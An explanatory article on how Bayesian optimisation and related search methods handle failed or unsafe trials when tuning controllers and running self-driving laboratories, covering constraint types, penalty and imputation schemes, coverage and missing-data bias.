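# Searching machine settings when some are unsafe: coverage, failed trials and lost information

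## Tuning a physical machine by trial, and what a failed trial returns

Most machines that move, heat or pump something run under a controller, a program that reads sensors and sets how hard to drive the motor, heater or valve. Every controller has numbers that somebody must choose, such as the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. A low gain makes a motor sluggish, while a high one makes it draw heavy current and perhaps oscillate. Engineers traditionally choose these numbers by trying a few values, watching the machine and trying again. Over the past two decades, researchers have increasingly let an algorithm choose which values to try next. A common one is Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to pick the next experiment.

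A *setting* is one choice of values for all the numbers being adjusted. A *trial* is one run of the machine at one setting, and a *campaign* is the whole sequence of trials in one search. The *cost* is the measured quantity the search is meant to minimize, such as tracking error or energy use.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, in which every trial ran on real hardware. Robots that walk, crawl or jump form the largest group, with 28 studies, followed by laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and quadrotors, with 26. Robot arms and grippers account for 17 studies, as do medical and assistive devices such as exoskeletons and prostheses. Industrial and process equipment accounts for 11 and vehicles for 5, and the other 8 include a wind farm and a combine harvester.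 These counts add up to 112 because some studies appear twice. The earliest study in the review, by Lizotte and colleagues in 2007, tuned the gait of a walking robot. Most of the studies adjusted fewer than ten settings. The reviewers searched mainly the leading robotics and control journals and conferences, so their counts represent published research better than factory practice.

On a real machine, some settings make the robot fall over, trip a cutout or spoil the sample, and the trial then ends without the score used to guide the search. In an invented example, a motor drive has one gain, which an engineer can set to any whole number from 1 to 10. The peak current in a trial is 10 A times the gain, and a cutout stops the drive if the current goes above 70 A. The search tries to minimize a score equal to (gain − 8)² + 1. It uses only trial results, without access to either formula.

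Gain 8 has the lowest cost, 1, but at that gain the machine draws 80 A and trips the cutout. The best gain within the current limit is 7, where the machine draws exactly 70 A and the cost is 2. The current limit is a *constraint*. Gains 1 to 7 are *feasible* because they satisfy it, and gains 8 to 10 are *infeasible*. Because the best feasible gain is right next to the infeasible ones, a search that stays well below the limit will miss it.

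### The search loop

Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes the loop. The search begins with a few trials spread over the range. It fits a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that uses the results so far to predict the results at untried settings. An *acquisition function* then scores each candidate setting by how useful a trial there would be. The search runs the machine at the highest-scoring setting, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats until it reaches the limit on trials. The method suits problems with fewer than about 20 adjustable numbers, where each trial takes minutes or hours and at most a few hundred trials are possible.

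In their review, Stenger and colleagues give the example of a cart that must keep a pole upright while following a moving target position. The target jumps three times in each 30-second trial. The trial's score is a weighted average of the errors and the control effort, and lower is better. For such tasks, they recommend starting with four more trials than there are numbers to tune. At the end, they advise choosing the tried setting with the lowest *predicted* score, because a lucky reading on a noisy machine can make a mediocre setting look best.

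All but one of the 110 hardware studies used a *Gaussian process* as the surrogate model. A Gaussian process gives every setting a predicted mean and an uncertainty, on the assumption that similar settings have similar costs. A function called the kernel states how similar, usually by letting the correlation between two settings fall as the distance between them grows. For measurements without noise, the predicted mean at a setting x is

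μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

where m is the cost expected before any trial, y is the list of measured costs, k(x) lists the covariances between x and the tried settings, and K holds the covariances among the tried settings themselves. The prediction starts from m, and each measured cost pulls it up or down according to how closely that trial resembles x.

Suppose the model of the motor drive starts with an expected cost of 20, give or take 15, at every gain, and the only trial so far, at gain 2, had a cost of 37. If the costs at neighbouring gains have a correlation of 0.9, the predicted cost at gain 3 is 20 + 0.9 × 17 = 35.3, give or take 6.5. A typical kernel would put the correlation between the costs at gains 2 and 7 at about 0.07, so the prediction at gain 7 is 21.2, and the uncertainty is still almost 15.

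For a fixed kernel, how much the uncertainty shrinks depends on where the measurements are taken, not on their values. A trial that returns no cost adds no entry to y, so the cost model's prediction and uncertainty stay the same, as if the setting had never been tried.

The most widely used acquisition function is *expected improvement*. For a cost f that the search wants to make small, it is

EI(x) = E[ max(η − f(x), 0) ]

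where η is the lowest cost measured so far and E denotes the average over the model's predictions at x. A result worse than η counts as zero improvement, not as a loss. Uncertainty therefore raises the score. Say the drive has reached gain 6, with a cost of 5, and the model predicts 4 ± 1 at gain 7 and 8 ± 6 at gain 9. The expected improvement is 1.08 at gain 7 and 1.19 at gain 9, so the next trial goes to gain 9, although the cost predicted there is worse than the one already in hand. Gain 9 draws 90 A and the cutout trips. Nothing in the formula refers to current.

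### What comes back from a failed trial

A *failed trial* is one that ends in a crash, a cutout, a manual stop or an unusable product, so that its result is missing or incomplete. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) gives two usual reasons why learning algorithms struggle to use such trials: the experiment ends early, or its data are scarce or corrupted. How much the search can still learn depends on what information from the trial reaches it, and there are four main cases.

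The trial may return nothing. If the cutout also cuts power to the computer that keeps the log, the row for gain 8 stays blank, and a program that skips blank rows will treat that gain as untried. *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) includes this case among the hardest in its classification and adds that such a violation may go unnoticed.

More often, a failed trial returns only a failure label, with no measurement. When Marco and colleagues worked with a four-legged robot that learned to jump, a successful jump gave a height and a current measurement, but a failed one gave only the fact of failure. Laboratory chemistry has the same problem. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) describes campaigns in which an algorithm proposes a molecule, a laboratory tries to make it, and only a successful synthesis leads to a measurement of the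 property of interest. It also cites work on growing thin films of a metallic oxide, in which the right crystal phase sometimes failed to form and left no resistivity to measure. A common remedy is floor padding, which replaces the missing measurement with the worst value seen so far.

A partial record is the data from before the failure. Marco and colleagues recount that experimenters in several studies of walking robots scored each gait by the distance the robot covered before it fell. That works because distance is a sensible score for both short and long walks. But the first three seconds of an oven's temperature curve would be little help in predicting whether the oven settles at the right temperature after an hour.

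Under some conditions, a partial record also gives a bound on the missing result. *Early Stopping Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (Stenger, Scheurenberg and colleagues, 2025) considers costs that are sums of non-negative amounts, one for each time step. Such a sum never decreases, so the total when the trial stops is a lower bound on the full cost. Suppose that gain 8 would build up its cost of 1 evenly over ten seconds, but the cutout trips after four. The running total is 0.4, so the full cost is at least 0.4. Entering 0.4 as the result would make the setting look better than it is. If the cost can fall during a trial, as the net energy of a drive does when braking feeds power back, the total at the stop gives no such bound.

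The same study used this property to stop trials on purpose. The algorithm ended a trial as soon as its running cost reached the lowest full cost found so far, because that setting could no longer beat the best one. The authors tuned the two gains of a controller that held the water level in the last of three connected tanks. They compared methods by the time each needed to match the typical final result of random search with the same stopping rule. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation took 34 minutes, and the version with early stopping took 22. After about 30 minutes of experiments, the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant, so early stopping made the search faster but did not improve the final result.

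*Information loss* is the part of a result that a completed trial would have recorded and the failed one did not. It is total for a blank row and smaller for a partial record. Greater loss does not necessarily harm the search more. In the early-stopping study's five simulated tuning tasks, a variant that recorded only that a trial had stopped performed about as well as one that used every partial record. That result does not carry over to cutouts. Under the stopping rule, a stop is evidence that the setting is no better than the best one known, but a cutout can interrupt a setting whose cost would have been excellent, as it does at gain 8.

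### When the campaign ends too

When the jumping robot falls, someone picks it up and starts the next trial, but if the fall breaks a leg and there is no spare, the campaign is over. In a campaign of 20 trials, an automatic shutdown during the fifth loses only that trial's result, while a burnt-out motor with no spare also loses the 15 trials that would have followed.

In *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022) build this difference into their definition of safe optimisation. They define a safety constraint as one whose violation causes an irrevocable loss, such as a broken machine or an injured patient. The campaign has an evaluation budget, which limits trials, and a safety budget, which limits violations, and it stops when either runs out. The safety budget may be a small number if the laboratory has a few spare kits. It is zero in their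 main example, a search for patterns of electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could set back the animal's recovery.

Ordinary feasibility constraints carry no such limit, because an infeasible trial may be useless but does no severe harm. Safety and feasibility are independent, so a setting can be feasible but unsafe, or infeasible but harmless. Kim and colleagues point out that an algorithm with a worse final result may be preferable if it ran fewer unsafe trials.

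### Kinds of constraint and types of problem

Le Digabel and Wild wrote their classification for optimisation by computer simulation, but several of its distinctions apply directly to machines.

A constraint is *quantifiable* if the search can learn by how much a setting satisfies or violates it, and *nonquantifiable* if the search learns only whether the setting satisfies it. The amount can sometimes be measured on only one side of the limit. If an operator kills a program after ten seconds, a run that finishes in eight has a margin of two seconds, but a killed run doesn't show how much longer it needed. The same is true of the current in the motor drive if the ammeter loses its reading when the cutout trips. The distinction affects the choice of model, because the search can interpolate a curve from numbers but needs a classifier for yes-or-no results.

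A *relaxable* constraint, typically a budget or customer specification, is one that a trial can violate and still give meaningful results. An *unrelaxable* constraint must hold for the outputs to mean anything. If the 70 A limit is a warranty term, it is relaxable, and a trial at gain 8 runs to the end and returns a cost of 1. If a cutout enforces the limit, the constraint is unrelaxable.

A constraint is *known* if it appears in the problem statement and *hidden* otherwise. Le Digabel and Wild give the example of a program that takes the logarithm of its input. If the problem statement says the input must be positive, the constraint is known, and the search can check it without running the program. If not, it becomes apparent through crashes. A failure with a documented error code is not hidden in this sense, because somebody can identify the cause. Hickman and colleagues place their failed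 syntheses in the most difficult class of constraints, which are nonquantifiable, unrelaxable and hidden, and require a costly experiment to check.

Real constraints can fall between these classes. Marco and colleagues could measure the constrained quantity after a successful jump but did not know the threshold at which jumps began to fail, so their model had to estimate it from the data.

The review by Stenger and colleagues sorts the resulting searches into types, three of which concern failure.

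| Problem type | What must be feasible | What a violating trial returns | Hardware studies, of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained search | The final setting | Usually the cost and the constraint value | 10 |
| Safe search | Every setting tried, and the final one | Usually both values, but the violation may do damage | 16 |
| Search with crash constraints | The final setting | Only the fact of failure | 5 |

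The type of search problem the motor drive poses depends on what the 70 A limit means. If it is a warranty limit, the problem is constrained search. A trial at gain 8 returns a cost of 1 and a current of 80 A, which shows that the setting exceeds the limit by 10 A. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, a review of work published between 2000 and 2024, notes that these algorithms may often sample infeasible settings on purpose to locate the boundary. If the cutout is in place, the limit is a *crash constraint*, and the same trial returns only "failed". If 80 A burns the motor's windings, the problem is safe search, and the trial must never take place. The search then needs at least one setting that the engineer already trusts, and must use trials within the limit to infer where settings become unsafe. Safe search algorithms, of which SafeOpt is the best known, keep a *safe set* of the settings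 that they currently certify as safe to try.

Three studies count both as constrained search and as search with crash constraints, so 28 of the 110 used at least one of these three formulations. More than half, 57, used the plain loop with no extension, but at least three of these still dealt with crashed trials. The review names two as examples of giving crashed trials a fixed penalty, and another as an example of scoring a trial on the data from before the crash. Counting only the studies that treat failures formally therefore understates how common failures are in this literature.

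### Finding the best setting and mapping the space

*Coverage* is the share of feasible settings that a search has gained reliable knowledge about, either by trial or by justified inference. The motor drive has seven feasible gains. A search that tries gains 5, 6 and 7, fails at 8 and stops has found the best feasible setting, so its *regret*, the gap between its best result and the best possible one, is zero. But its coverage by trial is three out of seven.

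How much inference can add to that figure depends on which assumptions the engineer can justify. If the physics of the drive guarantees that the cost is quadratic in the gain, the three measured costs determine the whole curve and coverage rises to seven out of seven. If the engineer also knows that current is proportional to gain, a single current reading is enough to predict the cutout at gain 8, and the failed trial was unnecessary. Without such knowledge, the model's predictions for gains 1 to 3 depend mainly on the assumptions built into the kernel, so even a confident prediction there would not count as coverage.

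Bayesian optimisation is unlikely to fill the gap. As Frazier explains, expected improvement assumes that a trial is useful mainly for finding a better result at the setting tried, so a region that the model already predicts to be mediocre scores close to zero. This is efficient for an engineer who needs one good gain, but less so if a heavier load next month moves the best gain down to 3, where nobody has measured anything.

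Active learning, a neighbouring field, chooses trials to make the model accurate over the whole range. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) calls this aim conceptually different from optimisation, because an optimiser stops exploring the rest of the space once it has found the best region. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives a typical case, in which active learning is used to model a high-pressure fluid injection system. The engineers wanted to predict the supply rail pressure for any combination of engine speed and control signal, but some combinations would have raised the pressure enough to damage the rig.

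To measure coverage, that study first had to estimate the true safe region by an extensive separate procedure. Few campaigns can do this, and without the estimate nobody knows how many feasible settings there are to cover. A common substitute is the size of the safe set, which Kim and colleagues list among the performance measures in use. The set includes every setting the algorithm has certified as safe, even those whose cost is still almost unknown.

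Some searches aim to map the safe region itself. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (2026) studies how to learn this region quickly, while keeping the cost of interventions below a set level, in mobile phone networks whose signal processing runs on shared computers. The method measures the size of the estimated region and requires the whole estimate to lie inside the true region with a chosen probability. An estimate that is too small leaves usable settings idle, while one that is too large leads the operator to try settings that break the specification.

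## What a search does when it has no model of failure

When the cutout trips at gain 8, the search loop has a setting but no cost, so the programmer has to choose what to record. The usual choices are to leave the trial out or to enter a fixed bad number, the worst cost measured so far, or a cost that the surrogate model predicts. All four keep the loop as it is and add no model of where failures happen, but they can send the search to quite different settings.

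### Discarding the trial

Suppose the search has tried gains 1 to 7 and measured costs of 50, 37, 26, 17, 10, 5 and 2. A quadratic curve fits these points exactly, and its minimum is at gain 8, with a predicted cost of 1. The search proposes gain 8, the cutout trips, and the program drops the row. The curve doesn't change, so the search proposes gain 8 again. In a campaign of 20 trials, the remaining 13 all go to gain 8.

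A rule against repeating a setting helps only when there are few settings. Here the search would move on to gains 9 and 10, fail at both and run out of candidates. But if the engineer could set the gain in steps of 0.01, the 199 settings from 7.01 to 8.99 would all have a lower predicted cost than gain 7, and all would trip the cutout.

In *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) warn of the same problem in materials research. If the program discards failed syntheses, the search may repeatedly propose similar conditions.

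### Recording a fixed penalty

Now suppose the program enters a cost of 50 for gain 8. A simple smoother shows what happens next. It predicts the cost at each gain as half the cost recorded there plus a quarter of the cost recorded at each neighbour. At gain 7, this gives

¼ × 5 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 50 = 14.75

and at gain 6

¼ × 10 + ½ × 5 + ¼ × 2 = 5.5.

The search now ranks gain 6 above gain 7, although the true cost is 5 at gain 6 and 2 at gain 7. The made-up entry at gain 8 contributes 12.5 of the 14.75 predicted at gain 7. If the trial at gain 8 had run to the end and returned its true cost of 1, the prediction at gain 7 would have been 2.5.

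The log still contains the good measurement at gain 7, but an engineer who follows the usual advice for noisy machines and picks the tried setting with the lowest *predicted* cost will choose gain 6. The outcome is worse if the search jumps from gain 6 to gain 8 and has never tried gain 7. A straight line from a cost of 5 at gain 6 to a cost of 50 at gain 8 gives 27.5 at gain 7, so the search may never try gain 7, the best feasible setting.

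A penalty p can also be too small. Gain 8 has a recorded neighbour on one side only, so the smoother rescales its weights to ⅔ and ⅓ and predicts (2p + 2)/3 there. If p is below 3.8, that is the lowest prediction, and the search returns to gain 8. The prediction at gain 7 is 2.25 + p/4, which rises above the 5.5 at gain 6 once p is more than 13. Gain 7 therefore has the lowest prediction only when p is between 3.8 and 13. Both limits depend on the costs near the boundary, which the engineer does not know in advance. Both would also be a thousand times larger if the program expressed the same costs in a unit a thousand times smaller.

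### Why a sharp step misleads a smooth model

A Gaussian process spreads a penalty to neighbouring settings much as the smoother does. The penalty can also affect the kernel's *length scale*, the distance over which the model treats costs as related, because the software usually estimates it from the data. *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems* (Stenger and Abel, 2022) explains that a fixed penalty can create a sudden jump, which contradicts the kernel's assumption that costs change smoothly. The software then chooses a short length scale to fit the jump. A standard kernel uses the same length scale everywhere, so predictions get worse across the whole range.

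In the earlier example with a single trial at gain 2, if a step at gain 8 halves the kernel's length scale, the correlation between neighbouring gains falls from 0.9 to 0.66. The uncertainty at gain 3 rises from 6.5 to 11.3, even though gain 3 is far from the cutout. Each successful trial then supports inference about fewer nearby settings, so the search needs more trials for the same coverage.

An engineer can avoid the jump by designing a cost function that rises gradually towards the failures. Stenger and colleagues note in their review that this may take substantial expert knowledge of the machine.

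### Recording the worst value so far

When a search maximises a quantity, floor padding gives each failed trial the lowest value recorded so far. This removes the need to choose a number for failures in advance. Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues proposed the method for growing crystalline films (*Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, 2022). If the first trial fails, there is no recorded value to use, so the program starts from a guess such as 0.

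The first comparison of treatments used two artificial functions of two variables, each running from −1 to 1. In Circle, every setting outside a circle of radius 1 fails, which is about a fifth of the square. Ridges connect its four peaks, so a search can follow them from one peak to the next. In Hole, a square region in the middle also fails, so half of all settings fail and the peaks are no longer connected. The highest peak of Hole reaches 1.85 and the others 1.52. Each method ran five times on each function, with 100 trials per run.

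The best constant to record for a failure differed between the two functions. On Circle, recording failures as 0 gave quicker progress at first, but −1 gave the best average result at the end. On Hole, −1 worked well throughout, while the search struggled to find good settings with 0. Both functions are positive everywhere, so a 0 looks much like a poor success and may not deter the search enough when half of the space fails.

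Floor padding made quick early progress on both functions without any tuning. On Circle it rose as fast as the constant 0 but finished below the constant −1. On Hole it found at least one of the peaks in every run, and often the highest. Five runs are too few to separate methods with similar results, but enough to show that a constant that suits one problem can fail on another. Adding a classifier that predicts failures, a type of method that the Anubis benchmark covers more widely, made the results less sensitive to the constant but tended to slow the search.

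They then used floor padding to grow films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic oxide used as an electrode in oxide electronics. The search adjusted the flow of ruthenium, the growth temperature and the distance between an ozone nozzle and the film. The grid had 400,000 combinations of these settings, and a typical machine of this kind can complete only a few runs a day. The score was the residual resistivity ratio, which is the film's resistivity at 300 K divided by its resistivity at 4 K. A higher ratio means a purer film.

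One of the five random starting recipes failed to produce the right crystal. The other four gave ratios between 13.1 and 33.4, and the program recorded the failure as 13.1, the lowest of these. The next recipe gave 35, and within 35 growth runs the search reached 80.1, the highest ratio reported up to then for films of this material under tensile strain. In an earlier study, the same group had adjusted one number at a time and stayed within the range where the right crystal was known to form. Floor padding let them search all three numbers at once over a wider range. They did not repeat the search with another treatment of failures, so it is unclear how much floor padding contributed to the result.

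The value 13.1 is a convention. Nobody measured it, and it is not a bound, because a film without the right crystal has no valid ratio. In the motor drive, the same convention can be wrong by a wide margin. Gain 8 has the lowest true cost, but floor padding assigns it the highest cost recorded so far. The assigned cost also depends on the search's history, and more thorough early exploration makes it higher. After trials at gains 5 to 7, the worst cost is 10, which lies inside the workable range of 3.8 to 13. After trials at gains 1 to 7, it is 50, and the search moves away from gain 7.

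### Recording the model's own prediction

The last option is to fill the gap with a prediction from the surrogate model, which by construction causes no sharp step. This does not help with the motor drive if the prediction is recorded unchanged. The quadratic predicts a cost of 1 at gain 8, so the program would record 1, the curve would not change, and the search would propose gain 8 again.

Stenger and Abel therefore record a pessimistic prediction for the failed setting, which they call a virtual data point. The program fits the model to the successful trials only, takes the predicted mean at the failed setting and adds three standard deviations. If necessary, it raises this value to three standard deviations above the best measured cost, so that the failed setting does not look like the best one. It also caps the value at the worst measured cost. The program recalculates the value after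 every trial.

If a model predicts 1 ± 1 at gain 8, the pessimistic prediction is 4. The best measured cost is 2, which sets the lower limit at 5, so the program records 5 instead of 4. The table shows the smoother's output for this entry and the others.

| Recorded for gain 8 | Predicted cost at gain 6 | At gain 7 | At gain 8 | Search prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 3 | 2 | Gain 8 |
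| 3 (a low fixed penalty) | 5.5 | 3 | 2.7 | Gain 8 |
| 5 (the pessimistic prediction) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4 | Gain 7 |
| 10 (the worst cost after trials at gains 5 to 7) | 5.5 | 4.75 | 7.3 | Gain 7 |
| 50 (the worst cost after trials at gains 1 to 7) | 5.5 | 14.75 | 34 | Gain 6 |

The tests of virtual data points covered ten simulated tuning problems, seven of which could crash. In those seven, between 7% and 52% of the sampled settings crashed. Virtual data points were compared with a simpler treatment of crashes chosen for each problem, usually a fixed value. Regret was scaled so that 1 is the typical result of random search. With the study's default version of Bayesian optimisation, virtual data points gave a lower median regret on six of the seven problems. For an inverted pendulum with two adjustable gains, the median over 50 runs was 0.13, against 0.72 with the simpler treatment. The exception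 was the path planner of an underwater vehicle, which crashed most often. Its median regret was 0.43 with virtual data points and 0.28 with the fixed value.

When the search used expected improvement to choose its trials, virtual data points did better on only four of the seven problems. Some of these differences are probably chance, especially on the slower problems, which had ten runs each. One of those, a milling tool, never crashes, so both treatments are the same algorithm there, yet their medians were 0.40 and 1.02.

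### Proposals that a laboratory cannot carry out

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed such systems for gels, polymers and similar materials in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*. They name constraint violations and fragile models of feasibility as the most frequent failures. Without an explicit model of feasibility, systems waste trials on mixtures that separate or set too early, clogged dispensers and instrument settings outside the working range. This is the survey's general judgement, and the survey gives no failure rates.

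Some of these laboratories now let a language model plan the experiments. A plan can look convincing on paper and still be impossible to execute. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) gives the example of a command to lower an eight-channel manifold into a narrow trough. Whether a command will work depends on the state of the equipment, including the current liquid levels and any earlier failures, so it can't be determined from the code alone.

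Anyone evaluating a search method has to decide whether invalid proposals count as trials. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025), language models chose reaction conditions from six datasets of existing measurements. An invalid proposal returned a missing value and still used up part of the trial budget. Under that rule, leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on five of the six datasets.

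On real equipment, a fixed penalty can enter the data without anyone planning it. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that sets up a Bayesian optimisation campaign, leaves the routine loop to an ordinary program and steps in when there is a problem. The goal of one campaign was to find a liquid mixture whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. When the platform rejected a proposed mixture as infeasible, the program recorded a fallback value of 180°, the largest possible contact angle, as if it were a measurement. This value was more than 100° above the best real results.

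The agent lowered the limit on ethanol, removed the false measurement and rebuilt the campaign from the 13 valid ones. It removed three false entries in all, and the campaign's best angle improved from 71.4° to 67.8°. The new limit excluded the rejected mixture, so the search did not keep repeating it even though the failure had been discarded. The limit also excluded every other mixture with more ethanol than it allowed, including any that the platform would have accepted.

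An impossible proposal wastes less if it is caught before the trial starts. On the same team's second platform, a flow-chemistry robot, software checks each proposal against the robot's current capabilities and rejects invalid ones before any chemistry begins. If a limit is known in advance, the search space can exclude settings that violate it. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot mixed three dyes and water in a fixed total volume of 250 microlitres to match a target colour. The Bayesian version of the search chose only the three dye volumes, which could add up to at most 250 microlitres, and water made up the rest. Six campaigns of 48 trials each ran without manual intervention.

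All of these treatments assume that the method choosing the next setting responds to the recorded results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) found that the language-model agents they tested did not. The agents performed just as well when the researchers randomly shuffled the outcomes, so they must have been relying on prior knowledge. For such an agent, it makes no difference whether a failure is recorded as 0, −1 or not at all.

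Newer models can do better. Qin and colleagues ran half of their campaigns with an agent based on Claude Opus 5 and hid from it that the task was about colour, so it had to rely almost entirely on the measurements. It matched all three targets, after 10, 23 and 11 trials. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 trials for the first two and missed the third. The ranking is tentative because each method had only one campaign per target. The experiment also did not test how either method handles failed trials, because the volume limit was known from the start.

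Sometimes a result is missing even though the setting was fine. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) examined 203 optical spectra from an automated film-growth campaign. The standard analysis failed to extract the property of interest from 20 of them. A language-model agent recovered 16 of those values by adjusting the fit within preset limits, and left the other 4 blank because it could not obtain a reliable value. If a search had used this property as its score, floor padding would have given 16 films with usable data the worst value on record. Wakabayashi and Otsuka advise treating such gaps separately from failed syntheses, for example by measuring the sample again.

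## How early stopping biases the data that remain

A search can handle a failed trial's missing result by discarding the trial, penalising it or predicting the result. The trials that finish can also bias the search, because they may not be representative of all the trials started. Whether they are representative depends on what makes trials fail.

### When the setting alone decides

In the motor drive, whether a trial trips the cutout depends only on the gain. An engineer who repeats gain 7 a hundred times gets a hundred costs, so the average at gain 7 is unbiased. The cutout leaves the log without costs for gains 8 to 10, but it doesn't distort the costs that are recorded.

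More trials cannot fill that gap. The true cost is (gain − 8)² + 1, but the formula

(gain − 8)² + 1 + 0.01 × (gain − 1)(gain − 2)(gain − 3)(gain − 4)(gain − 5)(gain − 6)(gain − 7)

gives exactly the same costs at gains 1 to 7, because the added product is zero at each of them. At gain 8 the true cost is 1, and the longer formula gives 51.4. No trial that the machine can finish will tell the two apart. Any prediction at gain 8 is therefore an extrapolation.

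Statisticians call this a lack of *overlap*, or a violation of *positivity*. Positivity requires every kind of case that an estimate covers to have some chance of producing a result. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that without it, the data may not determine the usual average effects of a treatment. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025), in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, call a violation structural if some cases are certain to drop out, and add that a larger sample does not fix such a violation.

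The gap at gains 8 to 10 does not reduce coverage while the limit stays at 70 A, because coverage counts only feasible settings. But if the engineer later fits a stronger motor and raises the limit to 90 A, gains 8 and 9 become usable, and the log has no costs for either.

### When chance also decides

Now take a small drone that has to hold its position outdoors, and suppose an engineer flies it many times at one setting. Half the runs are calm and cost 2. The other half are windy and cost 12 if they finish, but a safety cutout ends 80% of them early. Out of 100 runs, all 50 calm ones finish, 10 windy ones finish and 40 windy ones trip. The average cost of the runs that finish is

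(50 × 2 + 10 × 12) / 60 = 3.67.

If every run had finished, the average would have been 7. In the review by Stenger and colleagues, tuning aims to minimise the expected cost, which is the average cost over the disturbances the machine meets, so 7 is the right value for the search to use. Another thousand runs would only bring the recorded average closer to 3.67.

The error can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second setting has a cost of 5 in any weather and always finishes. Its true average is better than the first setting's, 5 against 7, but its recorded average is worse, 5 against 3.67. A search that discards failed trials will therefore choose the first setting, which trips in 40% of its runs. The search will also score some improvements as setbacks. If an engineer makes the first setting robust enough to finish every windy run at a cost of 12, its recorded average rises from 3.67 to 7.

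The figure of 7 describes flights without a cutout. Xuan and colleagues call a similar quantity in medical statistics a hypothetical estimand. It is the effect a trial would have shown if, for example, no patient had switched treatment. If the drone will fly with its cutout on, the engineer also has to decide how bad it is for the cutout to trip, which can't be determined by averaging flight costs.

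Medical studies have the same bias when patients leave early. If a patient is alive when she leaves after two years, her survival time is *censored*, meaning the researchers know only that it is longer than two years. *Selection bias due to loss to follow up in cohort studies* (Howe, Cole and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which heavy drinkers are more likely than others both to leave and to die. The people who remain then drink less than the original group, so the study overestimates survival. Heavy drinking has the same role as the wind, since it makes both a bad outcome and a lost record more likely.

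Uneven losses do not always bias the comparison between settings. A loose cable might interrupt 10% of the runs at one setting and 50% at another, regardless of the weather. Each setting's average would still be right, and so would the comparison between them. Only an average over the whole campaign would be wrong, because it would include too many runs at the first setting. Similarly, Howe and colleagues explain that if losses of patients depend only on the exposure under study, they can bias the overall survival rate without biasing the comparison between exposed and unexposed people.

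### Types of missing data

Statisticians usually sort missing data into three types, a scheme that goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976). Data are *missing completely at random* if the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the data, as when a faulty memory card loses one log in ten at random. They are *missing at random* if that chance depends only on values still in the log. They are *missing not at random* if it depends on the missing values, even after accounting for everything in the log. In the strict sense, *informative censoring* belongs to this last type, but Howe and colleagues use the term for any loss related to the outcome.

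Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that the literature used the middle term inconsistently, and they set out exact definitions. Let y be the full list of costs, including those that nobody saw, and let m be the pattern that shows which of them the log holds. The data are missing at random if

P(m | y) = P(m | y*)

for any two lists y and y* that agree on all the recorded costs. Suppose three drone runs give a cost of 2, a blank and a cost of 12. The condition holds if this pattern was equally likely whether the middle run would have cost 2 or 12. Without wind readings it fails, because a run that would have cost 2 never trips and a run that would have cost 12 usually does. If the log has the wind for all three runs, the condition holds, because the wind already accounts for the chance of a trip.

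In the motor drive, the chance that a cost is missing depends on the setting but not on the cost itself. Some authors call this *covariate-dependent missingness completely at random*. It is one of the least harmful types of missing data, but it still leaves no recorded costs for gains 8 to 10. An engineer therefore has to check separately whether the recorded costs are sound and whether they cover the region of interest.

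Rubin showed that a Bayesian analysis can ignore why data are missing under two conditions. The data must be missing at random, and the unknown parameters that determine which data are missing must be distinct from those that determine the results. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model, so it can leave out the failed trials at gain 8 without biasing its predictions at the other gains. The second condition is easier to violate on real hardware. If a worn bearing raises both the current and the tracking error, the gain at which the cutout starts to trip is evidence about the cost, and a model that ignores the failures loses that evidence. Seaman and colleagues warn that practitioners may read "ignorable" as permission to forget that data are missing.

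The conditions are stricter for methods that ask how an average would behave over many repetitions of a campaign. A search can break them without a single failure, because it uses earlier results to choose later trials. Suppose the engineer switches off the drone's cutout, and the program repeats a setting once if the first run costs 2 but abandons it if the first run costs 12. Half the time, the recorded average is then 12. Otherwise it is the average of two runs, which is equally likely to be 2 or 7. Over many campaigns, the recorded average comes to

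½ × 12 + ½ × (½ × 2 + ½ × 7) = 8.25,

although the true average is 7. A Bayesian model that uses the individual runs needs no correction, because the decision to abandon the setting depended only on a cost in the log.

Seaman and colleagues recount a public disagreement over the difference between the two approaches. The statistician Daniel Heitjan described a dataset in which values could have gone missing but none did, and called it missing at random. Peter Diggle replied that it was not, because the chance of a value going missing still depended on the value itself. Heitjan's definition covers only the pattern of missing values that occurred, while Diggle's covers every pattern that could have occurred. A Bayesian model of a campaign in which every run happened to finish requires only that the data be missing at random by Heitjan's definition.

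### Weighting the runs that finished

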